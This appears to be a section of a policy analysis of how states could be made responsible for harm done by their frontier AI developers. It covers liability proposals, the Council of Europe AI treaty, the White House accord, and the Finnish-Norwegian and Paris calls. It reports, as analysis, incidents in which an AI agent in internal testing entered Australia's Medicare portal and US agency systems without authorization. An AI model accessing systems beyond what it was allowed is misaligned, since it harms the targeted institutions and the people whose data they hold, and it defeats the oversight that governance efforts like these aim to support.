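In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done harm too great to compensate. The developer would then pay for the risk it took before a catastrophe left it unable to pay. Weil would combine this with compulsory liability insurance.

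A rough calculation shows how such a rule could work. Let *p* be the chance that a risky project causes a limited accident, *q* the chance that it causes an uncompensable catastrophe, and *L* the value of what the catastrophe would destroy. The developer faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe if the extra damages *D* for a limited accident satisfy *p* × *D* = *q* × *L*. Take a project with a 1% chance of a limited accident and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe:

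*D* = (0.000001 × $10 trillion) ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

The developer would owe $1 billion on top of the damage it did. But if an expert witness put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000, it would owe $10 billion, and nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart. The rule would also fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself, or if the limited accidents had different causes and so gave little evidence of the larger danger.

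The idea is also hard to apply between states. Damages in the law of state responsibility are compensatory, and the International Law Commission's commentary rules out using them to punish. Li reports a prevailing view that punitive damages are irrelevant under the Liability Convention because compensation has no upper limit. A treaty would have to provide expressly for near-miss payments, perhaps as fixed charges for listed events, such as an AI agent entering another state's infrastructure. With a fixed charge of $1 billion, a court would not have to estimate the chance of disaster, and a state could owe the money even if nobody had suffered damage. The Medicare intrusion and the attack on Hugging Face would be natural candidates for the list, but governments would bargain hard over the amounts.

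Payments for near misses would at best supplement prior authorization and continuing supervision. A government can refuse to license a training run without putting a monetary value on extinction, and it could also stop a company willing to risk everything it owned.

### The record of the Liability Convention

Li found only one formal claim under the Liability Convention in the more than fifty years up to November 2024. Canada made it after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over the country's north in January 1978. Canada spent about C$14 million on the clean-up, claimed C$6 million and accepted about C$3 million in 1981.

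Li treats the outcome as a success, with some reason, because the two governments could skip the question of fault and negotiate only about money. The claim also set a useful example for AI, since Canada sought the cost of finding and removing the debris although it had injured no one directly. If an AI treaty used similar words, Australia could cite the claim to recover what Services Australia spent on investigating the Medicare intrusion. But Canada received only about a fifth of what it had spent, even though the case was unusually easy. The Soviet Union acknowledged that the satellite was its own, the damage was on the ground, and a government had launched it.

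Falling satellites seldom hurt anyone, which partly explains the lack of claims under the Convention and makes it a poor guide to how governments would behave if accidents were common. Governments also appear reluctant to claim compensation from each other. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, fallout contaminated farmland across Europe, but no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union, which belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention. Australia complained to OpenAI about the Medicare intrusion but did not publicly demand anything from Washington. If allies prefer to settle such matters quietly, victims cannot rely on a rule that only their governments can invoke.

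Crootof's proposal for war torts would let an independent official, whom she calls an International Representative Plaintiff, sue a state on behalf of injured people. Individuals and governments could both ask the official to take up a case. An AI treaty could also let victims claim directly from a fund to which states with frontier developers contributed. Either change would give victims' home governments less control over claims, which is one reason powerful states might refuse it.

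The Convention may have had more effect by encouraging precautions than through claims. Because a launching state must pay for damage when its companies' space objects fall on other countries, it has reason to require reimbursement and insurance in their licences, and Makapela explains insurance rules in this way. This effect is hard to separate from that of Article VI, which requires states to authorize and supervise private activities anyway. Still, it supports the argument that liability gives governments a reason to supervise, and it suggests that state liability for AI could be useful even if Belmora never filed a claim. That would depend on Ardenia's finance ministry believing that Belmora might file one, and one settlement from 1981 gives the ministry little reason to believe that.

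## What did governments accept in the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

No treaty yet makes a state pay for damage done by an AI company. Governments have finished negotiating one binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The most contentious question in the negotiations was what obligations states should have regarding private companies. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

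The treaty covers human rights, not catastrophes or damage abroad, and China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. Even so, it is the only case in which governments have agreed on binding promises to each other about AI companies.

### Who wanted companies left out

The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, reconstructs the talks largely from interviews. The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules for AI used by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, but not for the private sector in general. Canada, Japan and Britain backed this position.

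The United States wanted an "opt-in" model, under which the treaty would cover companies only if a government chose to apply it to them. The European Commission wanted an "opt-out" model, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. The Commission argued that AI could threaten people's rights whether a ministry or a company used it.

The United States and the EU each defended their existing domestic approach. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and President Biden's 2023 executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little authority to make promises about companies. The EU was finishing its AI Act, which regulates companies directly, and its officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. But the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting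 signatories than about a demanding text. This weakened their bargaining position with the United States, which would sign only on its own terms.

Companies had little reason to lobby hard. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and European firms would have to obey the AI Act anyway. Hoxtell notes that their attendance dropped considerably after a working draft came out in July 2023.

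Civil-society groups wanted the same duties for the public and private sectors, but governments excluded them from the group that drafted the treaty. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces a protest that the Center and three other groups made in January 2023. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly had also always wanted the treaty to cover companies. It approved the final draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between public and private actors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*.

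### From one rule to two

The opening articles of the July 2023 draft, which Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) reproduces, drew no line between public and private actors. By December the negotiators had split. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month offered three versions of Article 3:

- Option A applied the treaty to any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
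- Option B applied it to public authorities and entities acting for them. For private entities, states would only take "appropriate steps".
- Option C had the same wide scope as Option A, but states would address the risks from private entities "progressively", while the public sector would have to comply in full.

The final article has the structure of Option B and the main verb of Option C, requiring states to "address" the risks from private actors. It no longer includes the word "progressively", so the duty applies as soon as the treaty binds a state. The negotiators also required each state to declare how it will comply, an addition Hoxtell credits to the Commission.

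None of the three options would have made a state answer for a company's conduct as its own. Even Option A would only have required governments to adopt measures on companies, so a government with good measures would have met its duty whatever the companies did. The published drafts show that several governments resisted a commitment much weaker than direct responsibility, but not that governments rejected direct responsibility itself, because nobody seems to have asked them to accept it.

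### Two ways to deal with companies

Article 3 first requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) includes contractors and private providers of public services among these private actors. If Ardenia's welfare agency hired Quillon to run a system that decides who receives benefits, the treaty would apply in full to that system.

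For everything else that companies do with AI, a party can either apply Chapters II to VI or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain the treaty's principles (such as transparency and privacy), its remedies and its rules on managing risk. A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

Hoxtell describes this result as the opt-in model and says the treaty excludes private-sector uses. That goes too far, because no party may leave companies alone entirely. According to the explanatory report, addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, though voluntary measures are acceptable. Ian Barber of Global Partners Digital, which observed the talks, pointed out in CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* that a state could rely on non-binding codes or self-regulation. A government whose developers have promised to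 test their models could therefore reasonably argue that it already complies.

### National security and unreleased models

The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, reasoning that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, could otherwise join without changing their behaviour. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the United States conceded.

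Under the final text, a party need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. One option in the December draft had allowed this only for "essential" interests, and only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that the party will comply. The treaty does not cover matters of national defence.

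The treaty covers the civilian uses of a model that also has security uses. It would therefore apply when a bank used Quillon's model, but Ardenia would not have to apply it when its intelligence service used the model. A government that saw leadership in AI as a security interest might try to exempt a developer's whole programme. The explanatory report counts against this, since it limits the exemption to activities that actually relate to national security, but the treaty does not appoint anyone to decide which activities qualify.

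The research exemption matters more for frontier developers. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Civil-society groups had wanted duties to apply from the design stage, but governments feared this would stifle innovation.

Most frontier training falls under this exemption. If Quillon trains a model for three months and tests it on isolated computers, Ardenia has no duty under the treaty to know about the run. The treaty would probably not cover the badly guarded server that held Quillon's model weights either, because storing a file is not testing. According to the explanatory report, a released model should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to [its] design and development". Once Quillon releases the model,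 Ardenia could therefore have to ask how it was built, but by then the most dangerous stage would be over.

The exception for testing has some value. OpenAI's agent apparently reached no personal information in Australia's Medicare portal, but a test that lets an agent loose near health records could clearly interfere with privacy, so the exemption would probably not have covered the test. The treaty still would not have helped Australia, because Australia has not signed it, despite helping to negotiate it, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

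Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. The December options made an exception for unreleased systems that a developer "tested or otherwise used" in risky ways, which would have covered a model that Quillon's staff used every day to write software. The final wording mentions only "testing or similar activities". Quillon could say that it had never made the model available for use, and Belmora could reply that Quillon's own staff were using it. The treaty doesn't define "made available for use" or "testing or similar activities".

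### The treaty and the space model

The treaty contains part of one of the four elements. How much of it a state accepts depends on its declaration.

| Element | If the party applies Chapters II to VI to companies | If it takes other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct responsibility | No. It must adopt measures to ensure that AI activities respect human rights | No. It must address the risks |
| Prior authorization | No. It must require testing before first use "where appropriate" | No |
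| Continuing supervision | In part. It must require oversight and monitoring of risks | Only as far as its own measures provide |
| Liability for damage | No | No |

The word "ensure", like "assuring" in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, could mean that a state promises a result or only an effort. The Council of Europe's treaty more clearly requires an effort, because the state must "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that companies respect rights. If Ardenia has a sound law and Quillon breaks it, Ardenia has still adopted the measures.

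The negotiators weakened the treaty's provision on banning uses of AI. The December draft would have required governments to create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on uses that are incompatible with human rights. The final Article 16 requires them to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban, so a government that considers one and decides against it has complied. Neither version covered authorization to train a model.

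The treaty's supervision requirements are stronger, at least as written. Article 16 requires the state's measures to apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring. Article 26 requires an independent body with enough power, expertise and money to oversee compliance. A state cannot avoid Article 26 by choosing "other measures", because the article falls outside the optional chapters. But the body only checks compliance with the obligations the state has, so if Ardenia only has to provide a voluntary code for companies, the body will oversee only that code.

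The treaty applies to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and its duties become stricter as the severity and probability of harm increase. It sets no FLOP threshold and has no special category for frontier models, so a flawed benefits system that uses a modest model could face stricter duties than the largest training run.

### Could Belmora hold Ardenia to it?

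Suppose Ardenia and Belmora have both joined the treaty, and Ardenia has chosen "other appropriate measures". An AI agent that Quillon sells then copies patient records from a Belmoran hospital. Belmora complains that Ardenia did nothing about a known risk, and Ardenia answers that Quillon had signed a voluntary code.

Article 29 requires the two governments to settle the dispute by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. Belmora cannot take Ardenia to a court or an arbitrator without Ardenia's consent, nor can it demand a claims commission like the one under the Liability Convention. Under general international law, Belmora could still call on Ardenia to end a breach, but it would first have to show that a breach had occurred, and "appropriate measures" is an easy standard for Ardenia to meet.

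Its other forum would be the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the treaty's members. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help with friendly settlements. Each party also reports to it, within two years of joining, on what the party has done about both companies and public authorities. Over time, these reports could make a voluntary code look inadequate beside other countries' laws. The Conference cannot order compensation or impose sanctions. It can restrict a party's participation only for a serious breach of the Council of Europe's basic principles, like the one that led to Russia's expulsion from the Council in 2022.

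The patients would depend on Ardenian law. If Ardenia had applied Chapter IV to companies, they would have a right to information that would help them contest the system's use, and an effective way to complain to the authorities. Because Ardenia chose other measures, the treaty guarantees them neither against Quillon. Hoxtell suggests that the European Court of Human Rights might use the treaty's principles to interpret existing rights. This would give some victims an indirect way to bring claims against European governments, subject to the Court's limits on claims from abroad.

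Article 25 could still be useful before any harm occurs. It requires parties to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. The exemption for research does not remove this duty. If Ardenia's regulator learned that an unreleased Quillon model kept breaking into hospital systems, it would have a legal reason to warn Belmora. But the article would not require Ardenia to make Quillon tell the regulator.

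Article 33 lets a federal country further limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. On matters within the states' jurisdiction, it need only inform them of the treaty and encourage them to act. This is the only reservation the treaty permits. It might matter less for frontier developers because Congress can regulate companies that trade across state lines, but the American laws that now bind those developers are mostly state laws.

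### One ratification in two years

As of 23 October 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU (Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). By then, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

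The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The treaty enters into force a little more than three months after it meets these requirements, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027. Fifteen signatories are Council members, including Britain and San Marino. With the EU's ratification, four small countries could bring the treaty into force without any government that hosts a leading American or Chinese developer.

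Three signatories had declared how they would treat companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, but its declaration covers companies that market, supply or use AI in the European Union, so it seems to exclude a European developer that sold only to Belmora. Ukraine chose instead to take "other appropriate measures". The United States had made no declaration and need not make one unless it ratifies.

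Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. A government gains a reputation for supporting rights by signing, whereas ratifying brings parliamentary work and then scrutiny by the Conference. Until they ratify, signatories have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, though it is difficult to think of an AI policy that would clearly breach that duty.

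Two years is not unusually long. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which also required five ratifications, opened in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. The United States ratified it in 2006, but Hoxtell considers US ratification of the AI treaty highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

### What flexibility bought

Hoxtell mainly criticizes the concessions on companies and national security, which he thinks will probably make the treaty less effective. He also argues that its broad principles allow countries to implement it unevenly, and that excluding outside groups from the drafting reduced its legitimacy. But he defends its flexibility, because principles can survive changes in technology without constant amendment, and countries with no AI law can join without copying someone else's. To make practice more consistent, the Council of Europe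 has published a voluntary method for assessing AI's impact on rights, called HUDERIA, and has trained officials from 30 countries to use it.

The report supports this case with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which still matters after more than two decades. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the convention is neutral about technology but specific about duties. It obliges members to make listed acts, such as breaking into a computer, crimes under their own law. This suggests that a treaty can leave the technology open and still specify exactly what governments must do about companies, which the AI treaty does not do.

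Flexibility was also supposed to increase participation. It won the American signature, and an opt-out text might have lost Canada, Japan and Britain as well. But none of the four has ratified the treaty, and the EU accepted a weaker text partly to include them. If they eventually join, the compromise will look sensible, because reports and shared interpretations can make a vague duty more precise. Otherwise, most members will be countries that would have accepted firmer rules on companies.

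Those members could not easily strengthen the text later. An amendment needs every party's acceptance, so a single government that joined because of the "other measures" option could block its removal. The preamble allows for a separate agreement on frontier developers, which would avoid that veto but bind only the governments that chose to join.

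## How have governments received calls for binding international rules since 2025?

The Council of Europe's treaty leaves room for a separate agreement on frontier developers if governments want one. Since 2025, dozens of governments have called for stronger international oversight of frontier AI. The United States has rejected international authority over the technology, while China has proposed a new organization to coordinate policy. Most of the governments asking for rules want them to apply to the companies, and have said little about what a state should owe when one of its companies causes harm abroad.

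### Washington's objection

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said much the same at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That month the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of a new scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. In a speech at the UN in September 2026, Trump attacked calls to slow AI down, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

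These objections are to international bodies having power over AI. A government could share them and still accept obligations to other states for what its companies do. The United States has accepted such obligations for biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" their development on its territory, whether by officials or private people. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system for verification. If a private group in Ohio built a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and the government had neglected the required measures, the United States would be in breach. The administration has not proposed a comparable duty for frontier AI.

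### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its starting point, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies made four commitments:

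1. to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. to empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
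4. to designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards, and the text states that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were among the executives who attended the signing without joining, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", which a later law could use as a threshold.

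The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, partly defends the accord. In a commentary, it argues that the government can enforce a public promise because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, could punish a company that breaks it. Audits may catch flaws before they cause harm, and if something goes wrong, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an accident. Cato also likes that companies choose their own auditors, who don't need a government license.

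Letting companies pick and pay their own auditors is also a weakness, since they can pick lenient ones. Under Ball's scheme for private oversight, governments would at least authorize the bodies that do the checking. Cato points out that a new developer that never signed the accord would face no clear consequence for ignoring it, unless courts came to treat it as the industry's standard of care. The accord also doesn't specify who decides whether controls are "robust" or which penalties the government may use. Cato worries that this vagueness lets officials punish companies at will, for example through export controls like those they imposed on Anthropic's models.

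Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. A 2006 law lets the US Federal Trade Commission act against deceptive conduct in the United States that injures people abroad, but this offers little to foreign victims because the agency decides whether to bring a case and other governments cannot force it to.

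President Trump's signature probably does not create a legal obligation to other countries. International law sometimes binds a state to its public statements. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had intended to be bound. But the four commitments Trump signed are the companies' own, and "morally binding" suggests that he intended no legal obligation.

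The accord could still count against the United States in a claim about due diligence. Because the United States signed a text that warns of models hacking into systems by accident, it would struggle to argue that it did not foresee such an intrusion. Australia could not use this argument for the June intrusion into its Medicare portal, but it could for one after 29 September. The United States would reply that the accord was itself the reasonable step. Australia's best answer would be that no American official is responsible for checking whether the companies keep their promises.

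### China's organization and the incident channel

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its suggested headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China presents the organization mainly as a way to align standards and share the benefits of AI with developing countries, which is a different task from licensing or inspecting developers.

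China has come closest to addressing state responsibility in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for respecting other countries' sovereignty and obeying their laws when supplying them with AI products. Because the initiative is a government's declaration of how countries should behave, this passage could be read as a promise about China's exporters. But it is only a political statement, and China's security assessment does not support it because the assessment excludes models sold only abroad.

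Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi met later that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

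The channel could change the two countries' legal position more than the dialogue does, because due diligence depends heavily on what a government knew. If Chinese officials report that an American company's AI agent is inside a Chinese hospital's network, the United States can no longer claim it didn't know, and doing nothing would look like a failure of care. The same would apply to China if American officials made the report. Neither government would have to accept direct responsibility, but officials would have to use the channel for companies' mistakes as well as for suspected attacks by the other state. Third countries would benefit only if one of the two passed the warning on.

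### A panel, a dialogue and a Council with vetoes

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and each Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The Dialogue's topics include accountability and human oversight, so governments could raise state responsibility there.

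On 21 September 2026, the panel released its first thematic brief, which covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Two days later, the heads of major AI companies came to the UN and asked it to regulate their technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned there that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

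In its discussions of AI, the UN has consulted private developers as experts and heard requests they made on their own behalf, without any government being responsible for them. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, allows private companies to operate in space only if a state takes responsibility for them.

The Security Council could impose duties on every state without a treaty. It did so in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt and enforce laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to authorize and supervise frontier AI developers. The United States and China would both have to vote for it or abstain, and the American statements make that very unlikely.

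### The leaders' Call

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces with its signatures, makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
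- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed and that the Call was not binding. By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

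The Call asks companies for mandatory testing and governments for coordination, although only a government can make testing mandatory. The most likely explanation is diplomatic, because a demand that governments legislate would have obliged the signatories to do so. The testing would also take place before deployment, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, which was in an internal test. The proposed institution could matter more, because if it could verify compliance, it would provide a check on states that space law lacks. However, the signatories agreed only to explore the idea, and a body that convenes states has no power to stop a training run.

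None of the Call's three demands would make a state responsible for its AI developers. Few of the signatories host a leading developer, so they gave up little by signing. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, a reason that fits most signatories. Countries that expect to be harmed by AI developed elsewhere have the most reason to ask that the host state pay for the harm, but the Call does not ask for this. They may have wanted wording that host states could one day sign.

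In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower request. They considered voluntary commitments inadequate and wanted an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced cyber capabilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue AI, which is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's signature on the Call three weeks earlier. Her answer also applies only to Europe, because the Act protects the EU market. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more receptive and was discussing an international council on technological stability, according to the Russian news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми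 ИИ-моделями* (2026).

### "Where harm crosses borders"

France and Britain joined a later text, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, most of them by video. The French presidency published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch foreign ministry published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch version lists nine governments and nine companies. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six governments and ten companies the day after the meeting, so the lists may have changed as signatures came in.

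| Governments | Leaders' Call, at launch | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | No | No |
| Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone | No | Yes |
| Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Germany, Singapore, the UAE and 11 other countries | Yes | No |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part for the United States but did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris text. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed only the Paris text, while Google and Meta signed only the White House accord.

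Two passages go further than anything in the Call. In the first, the signatories make a political promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. The promise also applies earlier in development than the Council of Europe's treaty, which exempts most research, because the developers promised to be able to shut their models down during training and internal use as well as after release. The word "recognized" weakens the promise, since a government could recognize standards that the industry had written for itself.

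In the second passage, policy makers recognize the need for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Nine governments thus accept that compensation across borders is an open legal problem, which goes further than the accord or the Call, but they do not commit to a solution. A framework could fit this description by making developers liable in national courts, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would, without making states responsible. The stated purposes also include legal certainty for AI companies, alongside the interests of those affected, and a cap on what a company owes could provide that certainty.

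The rest of the declaration weighs against state liability. It assigns responsibility to "all actors in the AI ecosystem, based on their role", and its opening paragraphs stress that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Although true, this is no objection to the space model, under which a launching state pays for damage on the ground even though it cannot prevent every accident.

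Companies signed the declaration alongside governments, which they could not have done with a treaty. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to supervising models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If each state chooses its own approach, a victim abroad has no common standard for judging the developer's home government.

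### Making companies earn their markets

Governments that cannot bind the United States or China can still set conditions for selling to their own citizens. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS summarizes, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argue that middle powers should do this together. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. Companies would have access to these markets only if their models passed pre-deployment tests and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

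Combining markets matters because a company can leave a small one. Suppose Quillon earns $20 billion a year, $6 billion of it in the countries that join. If testing delays a new model there by two months, Quillon loses at most $1 billion in sales, while refusing the tests would cost it $6 billion every year, so it will probably accept them. If Belmora acted alone and accounted for $100 million of those sales, Quillon might leave rather than show its model to outside auditors.

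Trager and colleagues also wanted to use trade, but against states that failed to supervise their developers. LaForge and Orr's version would do less harm to Ardenia's other companies, and nobody would have to accuse a government of wrongdoing. For the same reason, it places no duty on Ardenia, which could let a developer that failed the audit go on training.

Market access is also a poor way to control harm that starts outside the market, such as an intrusion by an agent in an internal test. A coalition could respond by judging all of a developer's conduct, so that a company that tested its agents carelessly in California would lose customers in Brazil. This would be closer to the supervision that Article VI requires, although foreign regulators would be doing the home state's work. Developers would object to showing a dozen governments how they run their laboratories.

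The larger obstacle is political. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules it thinks discriminate against American companies, and Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. The EU already sets conditions for access to its market through the AI Act, so the proposal would mean acting jointly with other states more than adopting new rules.

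### Australia chooses the company

Australia signed the Call three days before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare intrusion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), he told the General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable and showed the need for standards. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that he at first said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law.

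On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes a plan for a new AI safety regulator that would oversee security controls during development and deployment, evaluate models itself and impose significant penalties. Companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. Companies that reported in time could expect some protection from penalties, but the government has not settled the deadline. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

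Reporting is the easiest part to legislate. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report incidents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. A deadline would have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the intrusion, but only better monitoring by the company could have caught it sooner.

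Officials are also considering a more ambitious criminal law, which would create a standalone offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. With an equivalent AI offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that an agent, or anyone at the developer, intended to break in. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

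A failure-to-prevent offence would treat a developer much as the law of due diligence treats a state. The developer would be liable for harm it should have prevented, unless it could show that it took proper care. Enforcement would be easiest against a company with staff and revenue in Australia, such as OpenAI. Supervising development would be harder because, without help from American officials, the regulator would depend on what a Californian company chose to show it.

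Australia made no public claim against the United States. Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain the breaches. Australia may have left the United States out partly because the US was also a victim. OpenAI's agents had entered sites belonging to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News, and Albanese cited this as further proof that AI needed international rules. Australia also relies on the United States for its security, and it had a weak legal case over the June intrusion.

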